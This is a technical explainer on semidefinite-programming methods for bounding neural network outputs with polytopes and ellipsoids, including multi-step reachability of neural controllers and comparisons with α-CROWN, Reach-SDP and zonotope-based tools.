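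Tests of the description used random tanh networks with two outputs, in 27 combinations of input dimension, depth and width. The generic constraints gave output intervals 38.7% to 94.8% wider than the description did, but took 40% to 95% less time because they needed two multipliers per neuron instead of nine. α-CROWN, a fast verifier based on linear bounds, gave intervals that were 7.9% narrower on average than the description's for networks with 16 neurons per layer, but up to 26.6% wider for those with 64, and wider at every depth tested.

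For a trained controller with 27 inputs and four outputs, bounds were computed in 180 directions in each of two output planes. A 180-sided polygon fitted around a disc has only 0.01% more area than the disc, so shape mismatch hardly matters here. The bounds were on average 1.2% tighter than α-CROWN's but took 28.5 seconds to compute, compared with 3.6 seconds for α-CROWN.

The gains were larger on the ACAS Xu networks, which use ReLUs. For these networks, Khalife and colleagues add constraints that couple the neurons in blocks of up to ten, and compute polytopes around the hidden layers. At each hidden layer, SDPs bound the neurons' outputs along the coordinate axes and along 25 singular vectors of the next weight matrix, the directions that the matrix stretches most. Linear programs over the resulting polytope then bound the next layer's pre-activations. Compared with interval arithmetic,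 this narrowed the neurons' ranges by an average of 39.3% at the fifth hidden layer and 61.9% at the sixth. Adding directions such as ±eᵢ ± eⱼ, which link pairs of neurons, raised the reduction at the deepest layer to about 96–98%.

The table gives the average width of the interval for the first output. The ratios are nearly the same for the other four outputs. NNV and CORA are reachability tools based on star sets and zonotopes.

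| Method | Average width | Time |
|---|---|---|
| SDP with hidden-layer polytopes and coupled neurons | 93.1 | 258 s per bound, plus the polytopes |
| SDP with coupled neurons | 128.2 | 239 s per bound |
| SDP with the basic ReLU conditions | 182.2 | 8.3 s per bound |
| NNV | 332.0 | 5.9 s per network |
| α-CROWN | 373.3 | 3.1 s per network |
| CORA | 5,241.5 | 0.16 s per network |

Coupling the neurons in blocks narrows the interval by 30% but multiplies solver time by 29. The hidden-layer polytopes narrow it by another 27%. They also improve the neuron bounds, and giving these bounds to another verifier, α-CROWN, reduced its output widths by about 33%.

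The pair directions take a lot of computation, because a layer of 50 neurons has 4,900 of them and each SDP at the sixth layer takes about 14 seconds. Using the weight vectors of the next layer's neurons as directions requires only 100 SDPs for a next layer of 50 neurons. Each neuron's pre-activation is a linear function of the current layer's outputs, so one SDP can bound each end of its range. Because certificates can be added, these bounds are at least as tight as those from a linear program over the polytope, provided both use the same constraints.

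## How is the smallest certified ellipsoid around the outputs computed?

An ellipsoid takes a single SDP, whereas a polytope takes one per facet and requires the user to choose the facet directions. The solver chooses the ellipsoid's centre, orientation and axis lengths together with the multipliers. These unknowns multiply one another in the condition that certifies the ellipsoid, so the condition has to be rewritten before a solver can use it.

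### Removing the products of unknowns

The output ellipsoid is the set of points y with ‖Ay + b‖ ≤ 1, the same form as for an input ellipsoid, where A is symmetric with positive eigenvalues. The lengths of its semi-axes are the reciprocals of these eigenvalues, so its volume is det A⁻¹ times the volume of the unit ball.

Squaring the inequality gives the output claim in quadratic form:

yᵀA²y + 2bᵀAy + bᵀb − 1 ≤ 0, with S = [A²  Ab; bᵀA  bᵀb − 1].

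The A and b that define the output ellipsoid are unknown, unlike those of an input ellipsoid. S contains their products A², Ab and bᵀb, so the DeepSDP condition is no longer an LMI.

In their paper on random inputs, Fazlyab and colleagues remove the products with a Schur complement, which replaces a matrix inequality containing a product by a larger one without it. Take one hidden layer and v = [x; z; 1]. Since y = W¹z + b¹, the vector Ay + b equals Fᵀv, where

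F = [0; W¹ᵀA; b¹ᵀA + bᵀ].

Every entry of F is affine in A and b. Let e be the vector with a 1 in the last position and zeros elsewhere. Then M_out = FFᵀ − eeᵀ, and the condition

M_in + M_mid − eeᵀ + FFᵀ ⪯ 0

is equivalent to

[M_in + M_mid − eeᵀ  F; Fᵀ  −I] ⪯ 0.

At [v; w], the quadratic form of the larger matrix equals vᵀ(M_in + M_mid − eeᵀ)v + 2wᵀFᵀv − ‖w‖². For a fixed v, the last two terms are largest at w = Fᵀv, where they sum to ‖Fᵀv‖². The larger quadratic form is therefore never positive exactly when the smaller one is never positive. The new condition is linear in all the unknowns, and its matrix has one more row and column per output. In a deeper network, W¹ and b¹ become the weights and biases of the output layer, and F has additional zero rows for the earlier layers.

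### The full program

The program minimises −log det A over A, b and the multipliers, subject to this LMI. The ellipsoid's volume is proportional to det A⁻¹, so minimising −log det A also minimises the volume. *Using SOS for Optimal Semialgebraic Representation of Sets* (2018) uses the same objective to enclose other sets, such as the attractors of dynamical systems, and relies on −log det being convex on positive definite matrices. Control engineers were already using ellipsoids to describe reachable sets, so the neural network version mainly adds the activation constraints.

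For a box of inputs and n hidden ReLUs, the unknowns are:

| Unknowns | Number | With 10 inputs, 100 neurons and 5 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Input multipliers | n_x | 10 |
| Basic ReLU multipliers | 3n | 300 |
| Entries of A | n_y(n_y + 1)/2 | 15 |
| Entries of b | n_y | 5 |

The ellipsoid program therefore has 330 unknowns and an LMI of size 116, compared with 311 unknowns and an LMI of size 111 for a single half-space. The slope constraints between all pairs of neurons would add 4,950 multipliers to either program.

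### What "minimum volume" means

The Löwner–John ellipsoid of a bounded set is the smallest-volume ellipsoid that contains it. Fritz John proved in 1948 that every convex body has exactly one. He also showed that shrinking this ellipsoid about its centre by a factor equal to the dimension places it inside the body.

The program returns the smallest ellipsoid that the chosen constraints can certify, because the LMI is only a sufficient condition for an ellipsoid to contain f(X). Fazlyab and colleagues describe their program as finding the minimum-volume ellipsoid that encloses f(X), and Hu and colleagues use similar words, but that would be the Löwner–John ellipsoid of f(X). The certified ellipsoid's volume is at least that of the Löwner–John ellipsoid and can be much larger. The certified ellipsoid need not contain the Löwner–John ellipsoid, because each only has to contain the outputs.

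Part of the excess arises because one certificate has to cover the whole boundary. For any unit vector u,

2(uᵀ(Ay + b) − 1) = (‖Ay + b‖² − 1) − ‖Ay + b − u‖².

The left-hand side is the claim for a half-space tangent to the ellipsoid. It equals the claim for the ellipsoid minus a square, so the multipliers that certify the ellipsoid also certify every tangent half-space. Solving a separate SDP for each half-space, with the same constraints, therefore gives bounds at least as tight as the ellipsoid's.

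### One neuron and one interval

With a single output, an ellipsoid is an interval. It can match the output's range exactly, so any looseness must come from the certificate rather than the shape.

Let y = ReLU(x) with x in [−1, 1]. The outputs fill [0, 1]. With the usual input product and the basic ReLU conditions, the smallest interval that one certificate can prove is [−1, 1], twice as long:

1 − y² = (1 − x²) + 2(xy − y²) + (x − y)².

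In the LMI, this certificate has A = 1, b = 0 and multipliers 1 and 2. The quadratic form of the larger matrix is −(x − y)² − (y − w)², which is never positive.

The pairs (x, y) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1), each with weight ½, show that no shorter interval can be certified. Over the two pairs, 1 − x², xy − y², y and y − x all average zero, so the pairs satisfy every constraint on average, although no ReLU outputs −1. An interval with centre m and half-length r contains y when (y − m)² ≤ r². If the constraints certify this inequality, it must also hold on average over the two pairs. There (y − m)² averages 1 + m², so r² ≥ 1 + m². The half-length is at least 1, and it equals 1 only when m = 0.

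Two half-space certificates give the true interval. The first one-neuron example gives the certificate for y ≤ 1, and y ≥ 0 is itself a ReLU condition. That condition doesn't help the single certificate because, like the linear bounds of a box, it has no curvature.

Adding a bound on the neuron's output in product form solves the problem. Interval arithmetic gives 0 ≤ y ≤ 1, so y(1 − y) ≥ 0, and

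¼ − (y − ½)² = y(1 − y)

certifies [0, 1] immediately. By contrast, adding the line y ≤ (x + 1)/2 above the ReLU graph doesn't help, because both pairs in the proof satisfy it. On [−5, 1] that kind of line repaired the upper bound, so a constraint that fixes a half-space bound may do nothing for an ellipsoid.

In deeper networks, interval arithmetic often overestimates a neuron's largest output. To see how much this matters, suppose that the user knows only y ≤ h in the same example and adds y(h − y) ≥ 0:

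| Upper bound h | Smallest certified interval | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0, 1] | 1 |
| 1.2 | [0, 1.2] | 1.2 |
| 2 | [−0.37, 1.37] | 1.73 |
| 5 | [−0.78, 1.18] | 1.96 |
| none | [−1, 1] | 2 |

For h = 2, the certificate is

¾ − (y − ½)² = ½y(2 − y) + ½(1 − x²) + (xy − y²) + ½(x − y)².

A bound twice as large as necessary removes only about a quarter of the excess length. Tightening the bounds on the neurons before computing an ellipsoid can therefore be worthwhile.

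### The same effect with more outputs

The doubling is an instance of a more general effect. Suppose that a ReLU network has no biases and that its input set is a box or ellipsoid centred at the origin. Negating every value in a run of the network leaves the quadratic conditions, including the slope constraints, unchanged. It reverses the sign of each linear ReLU condition, which therefore averages zero over the original and negated runs. As a result, the basic constraints do not distinguish the outputs from their negatives, so the smallest certified ellipsoid is centred at the origin and contains −y for every output y.

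The basic constraints give a looser ellipsoid as the number of outputs grows. If a network applies a ReLU to each of n inputs in [−1, 1], the outputs fill the cube [0, 1]ⁿ. The Löwner–John ellipsoid of this cube is a ball of radius √n/2, but the smallest ellipsoid that the basic constraints can certify is a ball of radius √n. Its volume is 2ⁿ times as large, or 1,024 times for ten outputs. Adding the constraint yᵢ(1 − yᵢ) ≥ 0 for each output yᵢ makes it possible to certify the smaller ball, because these products sum to n/4 − Σ(yᵢ − ½)².

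Bounds on the neurons alone are not always enough. The network with output (x, ReLU(x)) on [−1, 1] has outputs whose convex hull is a triangle with area 0.5. Writing y for the ReLU output, the smallest certified ellipses are:

| Constraints | Area of the ellipse |
|---|---|
| Input product and basic ReLU conditions | 3.14 |
| The same, plus y(1 − y) ≥ 0 | 2.42 |
| The same as the second row, plus (y − x)(1 + x) ≥ 0 | 1.21 |

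The last row gives the smallest ellipse containing the triangle (its Löwner–John ellipse), so adding more constraints cannot improve the result. The final constraint is the product of a neuron inequality and an input bound, like the products that tightened the half-space bounds.

Multiplying the slacks of the triangle's sides in pairs gives these products. Three half-space SDPs can certify the sides, whose slacks are y, y − x and 1 + x − 2y. Because y² = xy, the pairwise products reduce to zero, y(1 − y) and (y − x)(1 + x). More generally, a user who has already certified a polytope around the outputs can multiply its slacks in pairs and add the products to the ellipsoid program.

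The ellipsoid program in the paper on random inputs uses the basic ReLU conditions and the slope constraints, without bounds on the neurons' outputs. DeepSDP allows such bounds as an additional constraint, and Khalife and colleagues include product constraints on both the pre-activation and the output of each neuron. The one-neuron example suggests including the product constraints on the outputs by default when computing an ellipsoid. These constraints add only one multiplier per neuron and don't enlarge the LMI.

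Khalife and colleagues also show the effect of tighter constraints in an example without a neural network, a car suspension whose control force saturates at 100 N. They computed an invariant ellipsoid, which the system's state never leaves once inside. For the projected ellipsoid, −log det was 9.71 with their fitted description of the saturation and 14.60 with a standard sector description. If the matrix P in this objective describes the ellipsoid as xᵀPx ≤ 1, the fitted description reduces the volume by a factor of about 12.

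### Volume or trace?

Volume is a natural measure of an ellipsoid's size, but an ellipsoid that is very long in one direction can still have a small volume. *Performance Bounds for Neural Network Estimators* (2021) extends the ellipsoid program to several inputs, each in its own ellipsoid, and allows any objective related to the volume.

One alternative is the sum of the squared semi-axes. It is easiest to use if the unknowns are the centre c and the shape matrix Σ = A⁻², so that the ellipsoid is (y − c)ᵀΣ⁻¹(y − c) ≤ 1. Let G = [0; W¹ᵀ; b¹ᵀ − cᵀ], so that Gᵀv = y − c. A Schur complement now gives

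[M_in + M_mid − eeᵀ  G; Gᵀ  −Σ] ⪯ 0,

which is linear in c and Σ. The sum of the squared semi-axes is the trace of Σ, also linear. The volume does not fit this form as well, because log det Σ is concave and minimising it is not a convex problem. The (A, b) form therefore suits the volume, and the (c, Σ) form suits the trace.

The two objectives can give very different ellipsoids. Suppose that a network copies its two inputs, which range over [−1, 1] and [−0.01, 0.01]:

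| Objective | Long semi-axis | Short semi-axis | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| log det | 1.414 | 0.014 | 0.063 |
| Trace of Σ | 1.005 | 0.100 | 0.317 |

The log det ellipse overestimates both outputs by 41%. The trace ellipse is almost exact for the first output, but its bound on the second is ten times too large. The trace is therefore the better objective if a safety limit applies to the first output, and log det is better if the limit applies to the second.

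The choice of units also affects the result of the trace program, but not that of the log det program. Changing the second output from metres to centimetres multiplies every area by 100, so the log det program returns the same ellipse in the new units. In this example, the change turns the box into a square, and the trace program now returns the ellipse that log det gave before. When outputs have different units, such as an angle and a speed, using the trace requires a deliberate choice of scale.

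### Flat output sets

Some networks have outputs that lie in a line or plane within the output space, so the output set has zero volume. For example, let f(x) = (x, x) on [−1, 1]. For every k > 0, the input constraint certifies the ellipse

¼(y₁ + y₂)² + k²(y₁ − y₂)² ≤ 1,

because y₁ − y₂ is always zero. Its area is π/k, which approaches zero as k grows. The log det program therefore has no optimal solution, and its objective decreases without limit. The length of the ellipse along the line y₁ = y₂ no longer matters either, since a large enough k can compensate for any length.

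This always happens when the network has more outputs than neurons in its last hidden layer, provided the program has a certificate. The weight matrix W¹ then has rank below n_y, so some combinations of the outputs are constant. The user can compute these combinations from W¹, state them as equations and enclose only the remaining coordinates in an ellipsoid.

Flatness can also come from the activations, where it is harder to see. If two neurons have the same pre-activation, their outputs are equal, but the basic ReLU conditions apply to each neuron separately, so the solver may return an ellipse with positive area. The slope constraint between the two neurons allows their outputs to differ only if their pre-activations differ, so it forces the outputs to be equal. Adding a valid constraint can therefore leave the problem without a solution.

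Requiring every semi-axis to be at least some small δ prevents this, and adds the LMI A ⪯ I/δ. The trace program can handle a flat set directly, since Σ may have zero eigenvalues. For f(x) = (x, x), it returns Σ = [1 1; 1 1], which describes exactly the segment from (−1, −1) to (1, 1).

### Correlated outputs

An ellipsoid is most useful when the outputs vary together in a way that the user doesn't know in advance. *SDP-CROWN* illustrates the problem with the unit disc and the weight matrix W = [0.5 0.5; 1.5 −0.5]. The image of the disc is a tilted ellipse, which the method encloses loosely if it allows only balls. An extension of the method allows ellipsoids whose axes are parallel to the coordinate axes. The areas of the tightest enclosures of each kind show how much orientation matters:

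| Enclosure | Area |
|---|---|
| Disc | 8.22 |
| Ellipse with axes parallel to the coordinates | 5.08 |
| Box with sides parallel to the coordinates | 4.47 |
| Box aligned with the tilted ellipse | 4.00 |
| Ellipse with free orientation | 3.14 |

For the network f(x) = Wx, the log det program returns the last ellipse, which is the reachable set itself. The user does not have to supply any directions.

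If the input set is a box, its image under a linear map has straight sides, so an aligned box can fit it more tightly than an ellipse. For the thin rectangle tilted by 45° in the discussion of facet directions, the smallest certified ellipse has area 1.26, the upright box 8.82 and the aligned box 0.8. The ellipsoid becomes looser relative to the aligned box as the number of outputs grows, as it did for the ball around a cube.

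*Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification* (Chen, Magron and colleagues, 2021) compares the two approaches on a handwritten-digit classifier. The network has 784 inputs, a single hidden layer of 87 neurons and ten class scores. For an input x, the hidden layer's output z solves z = ReLU(Wz + Ux + u), so each neuron can depend on the others. The ReLU conditions are still quadratic in x and z, and the same log det program applies.

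To verify an image with half-spaces, they solved up to nine SDPs, one for each wrong class. With an ellipsoid, they solved one SDP and then checked that the correct class has the highest score at every point of the ellipsoid. This check takes almost no time because the largest value of cᵀy on the ellipsoid has the closed form −cᵀA⁻¹b + ‖A⁻¹c‖. The table gives the share of the first 100 test images that each method verified, with the attack limit for comparison.

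| Perturbation | Half-spaces | Ellipsoid | Attack limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, size 0.1 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| ℓ∞, size 0.01 | 99% | 92% | 99% |
| ℓ∞, size 0.05 | 24% | 0% | 82% |
| ℓ∞, size 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 15% |

The half-space method took about 1,350 seconds per image because it solves nine SDPs, each taking about 150 seconds. The ellipsoid method solves a single SDP, which took about 500 seconds. It verifies nearly as many images as the half-space method for small perturbations, but none at an ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.05.

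The ellipsoid could not have verified an image that the half-spaces missed, because both programs use the same constraints and a certificate for an ellipsoid also certifies every half-space tangent to it. The ellipsoid is at a further disadvantage because its program minimises volume in ten dimensions, which doesn't particularly shorten it in the nine directions that decide the classification. Chen and colleagues also leave upper bounds on the neurons out of the ellipsoid program. They did not test whether adding these bounds would narrow the gap, though the one-neuron example suggests it could.

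When the facet directions are unknown, a user can compute an ellipsoid first and use its axes as the directions. This takes one SDP for the ellipsoid and 2n_y SDPs for the half-spaces. Each half-space is at least as tight as the ellipsoid in its direction, and the intersection of the ellipsoid with the half-spaces still contains every output. For the tilted rectangle, the axes of the ellipse are parallel to the sides, so the four half-spaces recover the rectangle exactly.

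## What happens when the output set becomes the next input set?

A network that controls a machine runs over and over. At each time step it takes the state xₜ, such as the machine's position and velocity, and returns a control uₜ = π(xₜ). The state then moves to

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + c.

A safety claim about this control loop covers many steps. For example, every trajectory from an initial set X₀ may have to reach a goal region after N steps without leaving the permitted states. Reach-SDP, the extension of DeepSDP by Hu and colleagues, computes a set X₁ that contains every state after the first step, uses X₁ as the input set for the second step, and continues this way for N steps. If one enclosure contains all the reachable states, so does the next, so the guarantee holds at every step. However, X₁ also contains states that the loop never reaches, and their successors enlarge X₂.

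The LMI for one step is almost the same as before. The next state is affine in xₜ and the network's last layer, so it takes the place of f(x) in the output term. If the control has to stay between u_min and u_max, two extra ReLU layers clip it:

p = ReLU(π(x) − u_min),  q = ReLU(u_max − u_min − p),  u = u_max − q.

Putting the state and the control in one LMI preserves the link between them. For example, suppose xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + uₜ, where uₜ = −½xₜ and xₜ lies in [−1, 1]. The next state lies in [−½, ½], but bounding the two terms separately and adding the bounds gives [−1.5, 1.5].

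### From output claim to input constraint

An ellipsoid computed as an output set can be used as the next input set with no extra work. The matrix S that describes it becomes P = −μS, where A and b are now constants and μ is the only input multiplier.

A polytope's half-spaces have no curvature, so the next step has to multiply them in pairs. A polytope with k facets takes k SDPs to compute and returns as k(k−1)/2 possible products. For a system with six state variables, the numbers are:

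| Enclosure | SDPs per step | Input multipliers in the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Box, usual products | 12 | 6 |
| Box, all pairs of facets | 12 | 66 |
| Polytope with directions ±eᵢ and ±eᵢ ± eⱼ | 72 | 2,556 |
| Ellipsoid | 1 | 1 |

These numbers stay the same at every step if the user keeps the same facet directions.

### How the excess accumulates

Suppose the controller outputs zero and the matrix A rotates the state by 45°. The square [−1, 1]² becomes a diamond with corners at distance √2 from the centre. The smallest box around the diamond is [−√2, √2]², which has twice the area of the original square. The next step rotates this larger box, and the smallest box around the result has double the area again. After eight steps, the true set is back to the original square, with area 4, while the box has area 1,024.

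A disc around the original square has 1.57 times its area, but rotating the disc leaves it unchanged, so the rotation causes no further loss. More generally, an invertible linear map takes an ellipsoid to an ellipsoid, and the S-lemma guarantees that the log det program finds the resulting ellipsoid.

Dividing the same motion into shorter time steps can make the final box looser, because each step adds another enclosure. Turning a square by an angle θ between 0° and 90° and enclosing it in an axis-aligned box multiplies its area by 1 + sin 2θ. A quarter turn in one step leaves the area unchanged, but two steps of 45° multiply it by 4, and 90 steps of 1° multiply it by about 22.

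Extra facet directions can remove the loss. If the user adds the four diagonal directions to the box's four, a 45° turn only permutes the eight directions, and the enclosure stays exact. A 30° turn needs twelve directions. If the angle is not a rational fraction of a full turn, no finite list of directions is enough.

Accumulated error can also make a stable loop look unstable. Let each step turn the state by 45° and shrink it by a factor of 0.8. The table gives the largest value of the first coordinate, starting from the square [−1, 1]²:

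| Step | True set | Box at every step | Disc at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 1.28 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 1.64 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 0.17 | 2.68 | 0.24 |

Each new box multiplies the half-width by √2, which more than offsets the shrinkage by a factor of 0.8. So the boxes grow without limit, even though every trajectory tends to zero.

### Disturbances

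Additive disturbances such as wind are easier to handle with boxes than with ellipsoids. If the state lies in one box and the disturbance lies in another with parallel sides, their possible sums fill a box whose half-widths are the sums of the original half-widths. The sum of two ellipsoids is generally not an ellipsoid, so each step requires a new ellipsoid that encloses it.

Let the two ellipsoids have the same centre and the shape matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂. In direction c, their sum reaches √(cᵀΣ₁c) + √(cᵀΣ₂c). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of this distance is at most

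cᵀΣ₁c/μ + cᵀΣ₂c/(1 − μ)

for every μ between 0 and 1. The ellipsoid with shape matrix Σ₁/μ + Σ₂/(1 − μ) therefore contains the sum. Here μ and 1 − μ are the multipliers on the two input ellipsoids, and the solver chooses μ to make the enclosure small.

For example, if one ellipse has semi-axes 2 and 1 along the x- and y-axes and another has semi-axes 1 and 2, then setting μ = ½ gives an enclosing disc of radius √10 ≈ 3.16. The true sum touches the disc's edge along the diagonals but extends only 3 along the axes, and the disc's area is about 6% larger than the sum's.

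This excess need not compound. Suppose the state starts at the origin, and each step rotates it by 90° and then adds a disturbance from the first ellipse. If the solver minimises the trace at every step, the enclosure after 2k steps is a disc of radius k√10, and its area is still only about 6% larger than that of the true set.

### A ReLU in the loop

The network adds a second source of error, because the SDP may not certify the best set of the chosen shape. For example, in the loop xₜ₊₁ = ReLU(−xₜ) with x₀ in [−1, 1], the state lies in [0, 1] after one step and is zero after two.

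As in the one-neuron example, a single certificate for both ends of the interval gives only [−1, 1] after the first step if it uses the basic ReLU conditions. This is the starting interval, so the second step returns it again, and the enclosure never shrinks. Two half-space certificates give [0, 1] after the first step. For the second step, write y for the state in [0, 1] and z for ReLU(−y). The upper bound falls to 1/8:

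1/8 − z = ½y(1 − y) + 2(−yz − z²) + ½(y + 2z − ½)².

Each later step divides the bound by 8. Interval arithmetic gives an even tighter bound here, since it shows that the neuron is inactive on [0, 1] and that z is exactly zero.

The user could instead treat both steps as one deeper network and skip the intermediate set. With x for the initial state, the best bound on z from the basic ReLU conditions is then ½:

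½ − z = ¼(1 − x²) + ½(−xy − y²) + (−yz − z²) + ½y + ¼(x + y)² + ¼(y + 2z − 1)².

The intermediate interval helps because it adds the product y(1 − y) ≥ 0, which the basic conditions for the deeper network do not imply. An intermediate ellipsoid adds nothing new because its inequality is already a weighted sum of the earlier constraints plus squares. Substituting that sum into the second certificate gives a certificate for the combined network. So, with the same activation constraints, one SDP over all the steps is at least as tight as a chain of ellipsoids, but a chain of polytopes can be tighter than that SDP.

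### The two shapes in Reach-SDP

Hu and colleagues tested each shape on a different system. They used polytopes for a double integrator, which has a position and a velocity as its state and an acceleration between −1 and 1 as its control. The network imitates a model predictive controller, which solves an optimisation problem at every step, and trained on 2,420 of its decisions. The preprint of April 2020 and the version published that December use different networks and sets:

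| | Preprint | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 10 and 5 neurons | 4 layers of 10 neurons |
| Initial set | [2.5, 3] × [−0.25, 0.25] | [3, 4] × [0.5, 1.5] |
| Goal set | [−0.25, 0.25]² | [−0.5, 0.5]² |
| Steps | 6 | 6 |

Both versions verified that all trajectories reach the goal and satisfy the limits on the state. Hu and colleagues describe the published enclosures as tight but show this only in a plot. They give no area ratios or solve times.

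The preprint uses eight facet directions, ±(1, 0), ±(0, 1), ±(1, −1) and ±(1, 1), which suit this system well. A bound on cᵀxₜ₊₁ depends on the current state through the direction Aᵀc, where A = [1 1; 0 1]. For c = (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1), Aᵀc is (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 0) respectively, all of which are in the list. For c = (1, 1), Aᵀc is (1, 2), which is not in the list.

The ellipsoids were computed for a quadrotor with three positions and three velocities. Its network has two hidden layers of 32 neurons each, and the initial ellipsoid has semi-axes of 0.05 for the positions and 0.01 for the velocities. Computing the ellipsoids over ten steps of 0.1 seconds verified that the positions reach a goal box after one second. Again, the papers show the tightness only in plots and report no computation times.

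Hu and colleagues advise using ellipsoids in higher dimensions. The experiments are consistent with this advice but don't test it, since neither system has results for both shapes. Kishida's closed-loop test of random inputs doesn't settle whether the advice is right either, since it uses only ellipses and covers only one step.

### A box that contains its own successors

If one step maps a set E into itself, E is invariant, and there is no need to compute a new enclosure at each step. The certificates for that single step prove that any trajectory starting in E stays in E for any number of steps.

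The developers of DeepSDP looked for an invariant box in the system

xₜ₊₁ = 1.2 [1 1; 0 1] xₜ + [1; 0.5] uₜ,

with both state variables limited to [−5, 5] and the control to [−1, 1]. The system is unstable without control. They trained a network with hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons on 6,284 decisions of a model predictive controller. For a candidate box [−ε, ε]², SDPs computed a polytope around the states after one step. If the polytope lies inside the box, the box is invariant. Four half-space SDPs are enough for this test, one for each side of the box.

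The largest invariant box they found has half-width 0.65 and covers 1.7% of the permitted area. They searched only squares centred at the origin and relied on a relaxation, so a larger invariant set may exist. They also plotted four enclosures starting from this box, each computed from the previous one.

A loop can have invariant sets of one shape but none of another. In the loop that rotates the state by 45° and scales it by 0.8, every disc centred at the origin is invariant. No axis-aligned square [−r, r]² is invariant, because its corners move to points on the axes at distance 1.13r from the origin, outside the square.

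### Constrained zonotopes

Another way to limit the accumulation is to let the description of the set grow. Zhang and Xu, in *Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems Based on Constrained Zonotopes*, use sets of the form

{x_c + Gξ : −1 ≤ ξᵢ ≤ 1, Fξ = g}.

Linear maps, sums and intersections of constrained zonotopes are also constrained zonotopes, so rotating a square or adding a disturbance introduces no error. With a ReLU, if a neuron's pre-activation can have either sign, the plane where it equals zero cuts the set in two. The ReLU leaves one part unchanged and sets the neuron's coordinate to zero in the other. Both parts are constrained zonotopes, and their union is the exact output set. But each such neuron can double the number of parts.

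A faster version keeps a single constrained zonotope by replacing each undecided ReLU's graph with the triangle between the graph and the line above it. Each undecided neuron adds four coefficients and three equations to the description, so ten undecided neurons at each of five steps add 200 coefficients and 150 equations.

In both versions, the state and the control share the same coefficients. Zhang and Xu point out that computing the two sets separately and adding them would give a looser result. The description also keeps the coefficients of the initial set at every later step, so it still relates late states to early ones. A box or ellipsoid with a fixed number of parameters discards most of that information.

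Zhang and Xu compared their methods with Reach-SDP and with Reach-LP, a linear programming method that Everett and colleagues published in 2021. They tested the methods on the double integrator over five steps, with the preprint's initial set but a different network. The partitioned versions divide the initial set into smaller pieces and enclose the successors of each piece separately. They measured the error by comparing the size of the last enclosure with that of the exact set.

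| Method | Seconds | Error at the last step |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained zonotopes, exact | 1.21 | 0 |
| Constrained zonotopes, triangle relaxation | 0.32 | 0.8 |
| Reach-LP | 0.03 | 330 |
| Reach-LP, partitioned | 0.89 | 19 |
| Reach-SDP | 56.0 | 207 |
| Reach-SDP, partitioned | 2,049 | 11 |

If the error is the excess divided by the exact size, the last Reach-SDP enclosure is 208 times too large, as though each step had nearly tripled its area. This seems to conflict with the tight enclosures that Hu and colleagues plotted for the same dynamics. The discrepancy may arise partly because the controller drives all the states towards the origin, so the exact set becomes very small and even a modest excess is relatively large. The networks also differ, and Zhang and Xu kept the software's default settings without stating which output shape or facet directions Reach-SDP used.

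The comparison changes both the shape and the ReLU relaxation, so it cannot show how much of the error comes from shape alone. It does show that the exact method can be fast for a small network, evidently because most of the possible sign patterns never occurred. Zhang and Xu expect the exact description to need simplifying for deep networks, which brings back some over-approximation.

### Hybrid zonotopes

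A union of many constrained zonotopes is awkward to use as the next input set. In *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes*, Zhang and Xu combine the constrained zonotopes into one set by adding coefficients that can only be −1 or 1. Each choice of values for these binary coefficients selects one constrained zonotope. For the network with output (x, ReLU(x)) on [−1, 1], one binary coefficient can select between the two line segments of the reachable set.

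A hybrid zonotope can represent a ReLU network's output set exactly, even when the set is non-convex, and can be used directly as the next input set. In the worst case, however, the numbers of binary and continuous coefficients grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Checking whether the set intersects an unsafe region also requires solving a mixed-integer linear program, which is NP-hard in general.

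To limit this growth, the user can let some binary coefficients take any value between −1 and 1. Relaxing all of them turns the set into a constrained zonotope. For sets that come from their exact reachability method, Zhang and Xu prove that this constrained zonotope is the convex hull of the original set. In the example with two segments, the hull is the triangle with area ½. The result does not hold for every hybrid zonotope.

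An SDP verifier could accept a hybrid zonotope as an input set. The coefficients would become the network's inputs, with (1 − ξᵢ)(1 + ξᵢ) ≥ 0 for each continuous coefficient and ξᵢ² = 1 for each binary one. The linear equations would enter in squared form. But the SDP could not return a hybrid zonotope, because each output bound it proves is a single quadratic inequality. The solver can find the offset of a half-space or the matrix of an ellipsoid, so the next step's input set has to be built from these half-spaces or ellipsoids.

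## How does the choice of shape change problem size and the networks that can be handled?

The input shape determines how many input multipliers the solver has to choose. For 784 inputs, the number ranges from one to more than a million:

| Input set | Multipliers | 2 inputs | 10 inputs | 784 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoid | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Box, usual products | n_x | 2 | 10 | 784 |
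| Simplex, a polytope with n_x + 1 facets | n_x(n_x + 1)/2 | 3 | 55 | 307,720 |
| Box, all products | 2n_x² − n_x | 6 | 190 | 1,228,528 |
| Polytope with m facets | m(m − 1)/2 | same for any n_x | same | same |
| Zonotope with m generators | m | same for any n_x | same | same |

On the output side, each half-space SDP has one extra unknown. An ellipsoid takes a single SDP with n_y(n_y + 3)/2 extra unknowns, which comes to 5 for two outputs and 65 for ten. A box around ten outputs takes 20 half-space SDPs.

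### The order of the LMI

The LMI's matrix has one row for each input, one for each neuron and one for the constant 1, so its order is 1 + n_x + n. For a network with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the order is 985, whether the input set is an ellipsoid, a box or a polytope. (Feeding a zonotope's coefficients to the network, or adding auxiliary variables for an ℓ1 ball, changes n_x itself.)

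An interior-point solver, the standard kind for SDPs, factorises matrices of this order at every iteration, and the work grows with the cube of the order. It also solves a linear system with one row per multiplier. The basic ReLU conditions contribute 600 multipliers here, so replacing an ellipsoid with a box raises the total from 601 to 1,384. For a controller with two inputs and the same hidden layers, the total rises only from 601 to 602.

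The number of multipliers becomes the bottleneck only when the list of products is long. With all 1,228,528 products of the 784-dimensional box, the solver would need about 6 terabytes to store the linear system, even if it kept only half of the symmetric matrix.

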